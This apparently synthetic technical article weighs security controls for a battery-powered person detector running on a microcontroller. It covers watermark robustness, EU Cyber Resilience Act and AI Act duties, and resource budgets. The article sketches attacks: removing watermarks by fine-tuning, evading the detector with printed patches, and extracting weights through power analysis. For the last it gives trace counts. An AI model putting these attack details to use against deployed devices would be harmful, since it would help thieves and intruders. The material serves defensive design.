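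Adversarial training and a watermark in the model's answers are one pair of controls that worked together. The device deliberately answers about 0.2% of queries incorrectly, and a surrogate model trained on those answers learns the mistakes. On Fashion-MNIST, the surrogate reproduced all of them, and the protected model kept 80.4% adversarial accuracy. The two controls don't conflict because the device changes the answers after the network has finished running.

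Fingerprinting also leaves the model unchanged. It tests a suspected copy for signs that it learned from the owner's private training data. Szyller and Asokan found no conflict between fingerprinting and adversarial or private training, but the method sometimes misidentified independently trained models as copies when their training data was similar to the owner's.

### Watermarks after compression

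Quantization rarely removes a watermark, because it is designed to preserve everything the network has learned, and results from very different models mostly support this. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found no visible difference between watermark detection at 8 and 4 bits. Most of the watermarks also survived pruning, but fine-tuning removed them. In *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025), one of two watermarks fell to 92.36% accuracy at int8, while the other stayed stable. Pruning more than 60% of the weights broke the weaker watermark but also made the model useless.

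*MeMark* (2026) tested spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. All 20 watermarks hidden in the internal activity of a language model passed verification after int8 quantization and after 90% pruning. A thief would gain little from pruning that heavily, since it raised the model's loss from about 5 to 46. However, replacing the output layer removed a watermark stored there.

A developer can also add the watermark during quantization, as in *Security and Real-time FPGA integration for Learned Image Compression* (2025). This marks the weights that will ship, though the last layer was hard to mark because small changes there greatly affect the output.

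Fine-tuning threatens a watermark more than compression does. It reduced the Fashion-MNIST watermark to chance level while leaving clean accuracy at 89.5%, so a thief with some clean data can remove the mark and keep a working model.

### The legal minimum in the EU

A developer can choose whether to watermark a model, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some other controls compulsory. It covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, including those that contain AI. Annex I of the Act requires manufacturers to assess the risks and, where relevant, to:

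- protect stored and transmitted data from unauthorised access, for example by encrypting it;
- protect data, programs and settings from unauthorised changes, and report corruption;
- fix vulnerabilities through security updates, which should normally install automatically unless the user opts out;
- keep the product's essential functions available during and after an attack.

The risk assessment leaves some room for judgement. A manufacturer could probably justify weak protection for the secrecy of its own weights, since a stolen model mainly harms the manufacturer. Sending a household's pictures unencrypted or accepting unsigned firmware would be much harder to justify. Manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years, so a design needs spare memory for the updates.

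The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send a first warning, even if the product went on sale before the main duties apply.

Until December 2027, wireless products also fall under an older radio equipment regulation, (EU) 2022/30. Its replacement takes effect on the same day as the Act's main duties (CAICT, *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30*).

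Harmonised standards will explain how to meet the Act's general requirements in practice, but they are running late. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) describes a draft that would give the standards' writers two more months without changing the dates in the Act. The delay matters for home security cameras, which the Act classes as important products, because their manufacturers can avoid using an outside assessor only by following recognised standards or certification schemes.

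Some products also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. For these products, meeting the Annex I requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. A 2026 amendment added a provision to the AI Act to align the two laws, and that provision has applied since 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*). The same amendment postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A sensor that only reports whether someone is present is probably not high-risk, but one that stops a dangerous machine could be.

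The current European baseline for AI security is EN 304 223, published as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It covers systems with deep neural networks, so even a small person detector falls within its scope. Its predecessor contained 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions, from design to end of life, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The standard is a useful checklist, but the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked directive or regulation, so following the standard doesn't by itself prove compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act.

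### A budget for a person detector

Suppose a developer wants to build a battery-powered person detector around the int8 MobileNetV1 0.25 and the NUCLEO-G474RE board. A motion sensor wakes the board about 2,000 times a day, and two AA batteries holding 20,000 joules should last a year. An external flash chip holds incoming updates, because the processor's own flash is too small for two copies of the 325 KB model.

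| Resource | Limit | Model and basic software | Left for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 512 KB | 425 KB | 87 KB |
| SRAM | 128 KB | 90 KB | 38 KB |
| Time per picture | 150 ms | 86 ms | 64 ms |
| Energy per picture | 15 mJ | 8.6 mJ | 6.4 mJ |

The 86 ms comes from Huckelberry and colleagues' timings on this board. The budget assumes 100 KB of flash and 35 KB of SRAM for the camera, radio and other software. It also assumes 100 mW of power while the processor is active, so each extra millisecond uses 0.1 mJ. At the full 15 mJ each, 2,000 pictures a day use 30 J, which leaves about 25 J for the camera, radio and sleep.

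The next table gives the overhead of each candidate control. "Measured" figures come from a similar processor or the same task, and "scaled" figures are calculated from results on other hardware or networks.

| Control | Flash | Extra time per picture | Other cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates and secure boot | 55 KB | none | about 0.5 s at start-up | flash: published estimate; time: scaled |
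| Ascon encryption of updates and alerts | 1.1 KB | none | 82 ms per update | code size: measured; time: scaled |
| Readout protection | none | none | harder to repair | chip feature |
| One picture every ten seconds at most | negligible | none | can miss a brief visit | arithmetic |
| Adversarial training | none | none | 12.5 points of clean accuracy | measured, same task but another network |
| Smoothing filter, 6 × 6 pixels | small | 59 ms | may blur small figures | scaled, assuming ten cycles per value read |
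| QUTE confidence heads | 3–14 KB | 2–14 ms | some false alarms | scaled from other tasks |
| Second copy of the 32-bit biases | 11 KB | 0.08 ms | – | arithmetic |
| Checksums for int8 weights | 0.1 KB | 2.4 ms | – | arithmetic |
| Decrypting the weights for each picture | 1.1 KB | 53 ms | 66 KB buffer for the largest layer | scaled |
| Shuffling all multiplications | about 1 KB | 3–9 ms, or about 180 ms | needs random numbers | scaled |
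| Trained-in watermark | none | none | 1–10 points of clean accuracy | measured on other tasks |

Shuffling has two estimates because the published 4–10% overhead may not apply to this software. At 86 ms per picture, the processor spends about two cycles on each of the network's 7.5 million multiplications. It reaches this speed only because it reads neighbouring numbers in order. Fetching them in random order would probably take at least six cycles per multiplication, or about 264 ms in total, far over the limit. Isolation isn't in the table because the board's Cortex-M4 processor lacks TrustZone.

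Signed updates, encryption and readout protection belong in the design whichever attacker the developer expects. Together they take about 56 KB of flash and leave 31 KB free. The same Ascon code protects both updates and the detector's alerts, so the device needs no separate TLS library. The signature check at start-up also detects accidental damage to the stored model.

### An attacker who can only show it images

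This attacker might wear a printed pattern to hide from the detector. Adversarial training is a poor defence against that. If the loss Costa and Pinto measured carries over, the detector's accuracy would fall from 86.1% to about 73.6%, below MLPerf Tiny's 80% requirement. On their own figures, adversarial training would improve overall accuracy only if more than about one picture in seven were adversarial. The changes it protected their person detector against were also about one brightness level per pixel, too small to print and photograph reliably.

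The smoothing filter fits the time limit with 5 ms to spare, but it wouldn't remove a large printed patch. Checking the motion sensor uses fewer resources, and it works because the sensor responds to heat while the patch affects only the camera. If the sensor fires three times in a minute and the network detects nobody each time, the device can send an encrypted alert with a picture. Dogs and warm air will cause some false alarms, and the device will occasionally send pictures outside the building.

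Limiting the detector to one picture every ten seconds stops an attacker from draining the batteries quickly. It then takes at most 8,640 pictures a day, and even at 15 mJ each the batteries would last about four months. But the camera may miss someone who passes within ten seconds of the last picture.

### An attacker who owns the board

The picture limit slows model extraction, at least for an attacker with only one board, but it does much less against power analysis. In the first layer, the network applies each filter at 2,304 positions, so recording one picture could provide up to 2,304 traces of the same weight. An attacker who needs 300 traces could get them from a single picture. Shuffling the 27 multiplications in each sum would raise the requirement by a factor of about 27², to 218,700 traces, but the attacker could collect these from 95 pictures, which takes 16 minutes at the limited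 rate. This assumes that the attacker can cut the recording cleanly at each position, which is harder in practice. Even so, such a short delay is a good reason not to use the time budget on shuffling.

Decrypting the weights for every image doesn't help either, since the processor still multiplies by the decrypted weights. Extra copies and checksums mainly protect against faults, and an attacker who damages a board they own usually harms only themselves. Rented equipment is an exception, because the person holding it may benefit from making it fail. In that case, the bias copies and checksums would add about 11 KB and 2.5 ms.

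Effort is better spent preventing one compromised device from endangering the others, by giving each device its own encryption key and never letting the signing key leave the manufacturer.

A trained-in watermark adds no memory or running time in the table, but it lowered clean accuracy by ten points in Szyller and Asokan's CIFAR-10 network. It could also help the other attacker, because if the secret pattern makes the network answer "nobody here", anyone who discovers it can walk past undetected. Fingerprinting avoids both problems, but the developer can rely on it only if the training pictures were private.

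| | Attacker who shows images | Attacker who owns a board |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the legal minimum | picture limit, motion-sensor check | picture limit, separate device keys, fingerprinting if the data was private |
| Flash left | about 31 KB | about 31 KB |
| Time per picture | 86 ms | 86 ms |
| Given up | resistance to pixel-level noise, some privacy, brief visits | secrecy of the weights from a skilled attacker, brief visits |

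Both designs leave 64 ms per picture unused. Using 8.6 mJ per picture instead of 15 mJ would extend battery life from 12 months to nearly 16. For a developer who must keep the weights secret from the owner, choosing a different chip or running part of the model on a server would be better than using those 64 ms for software controls.
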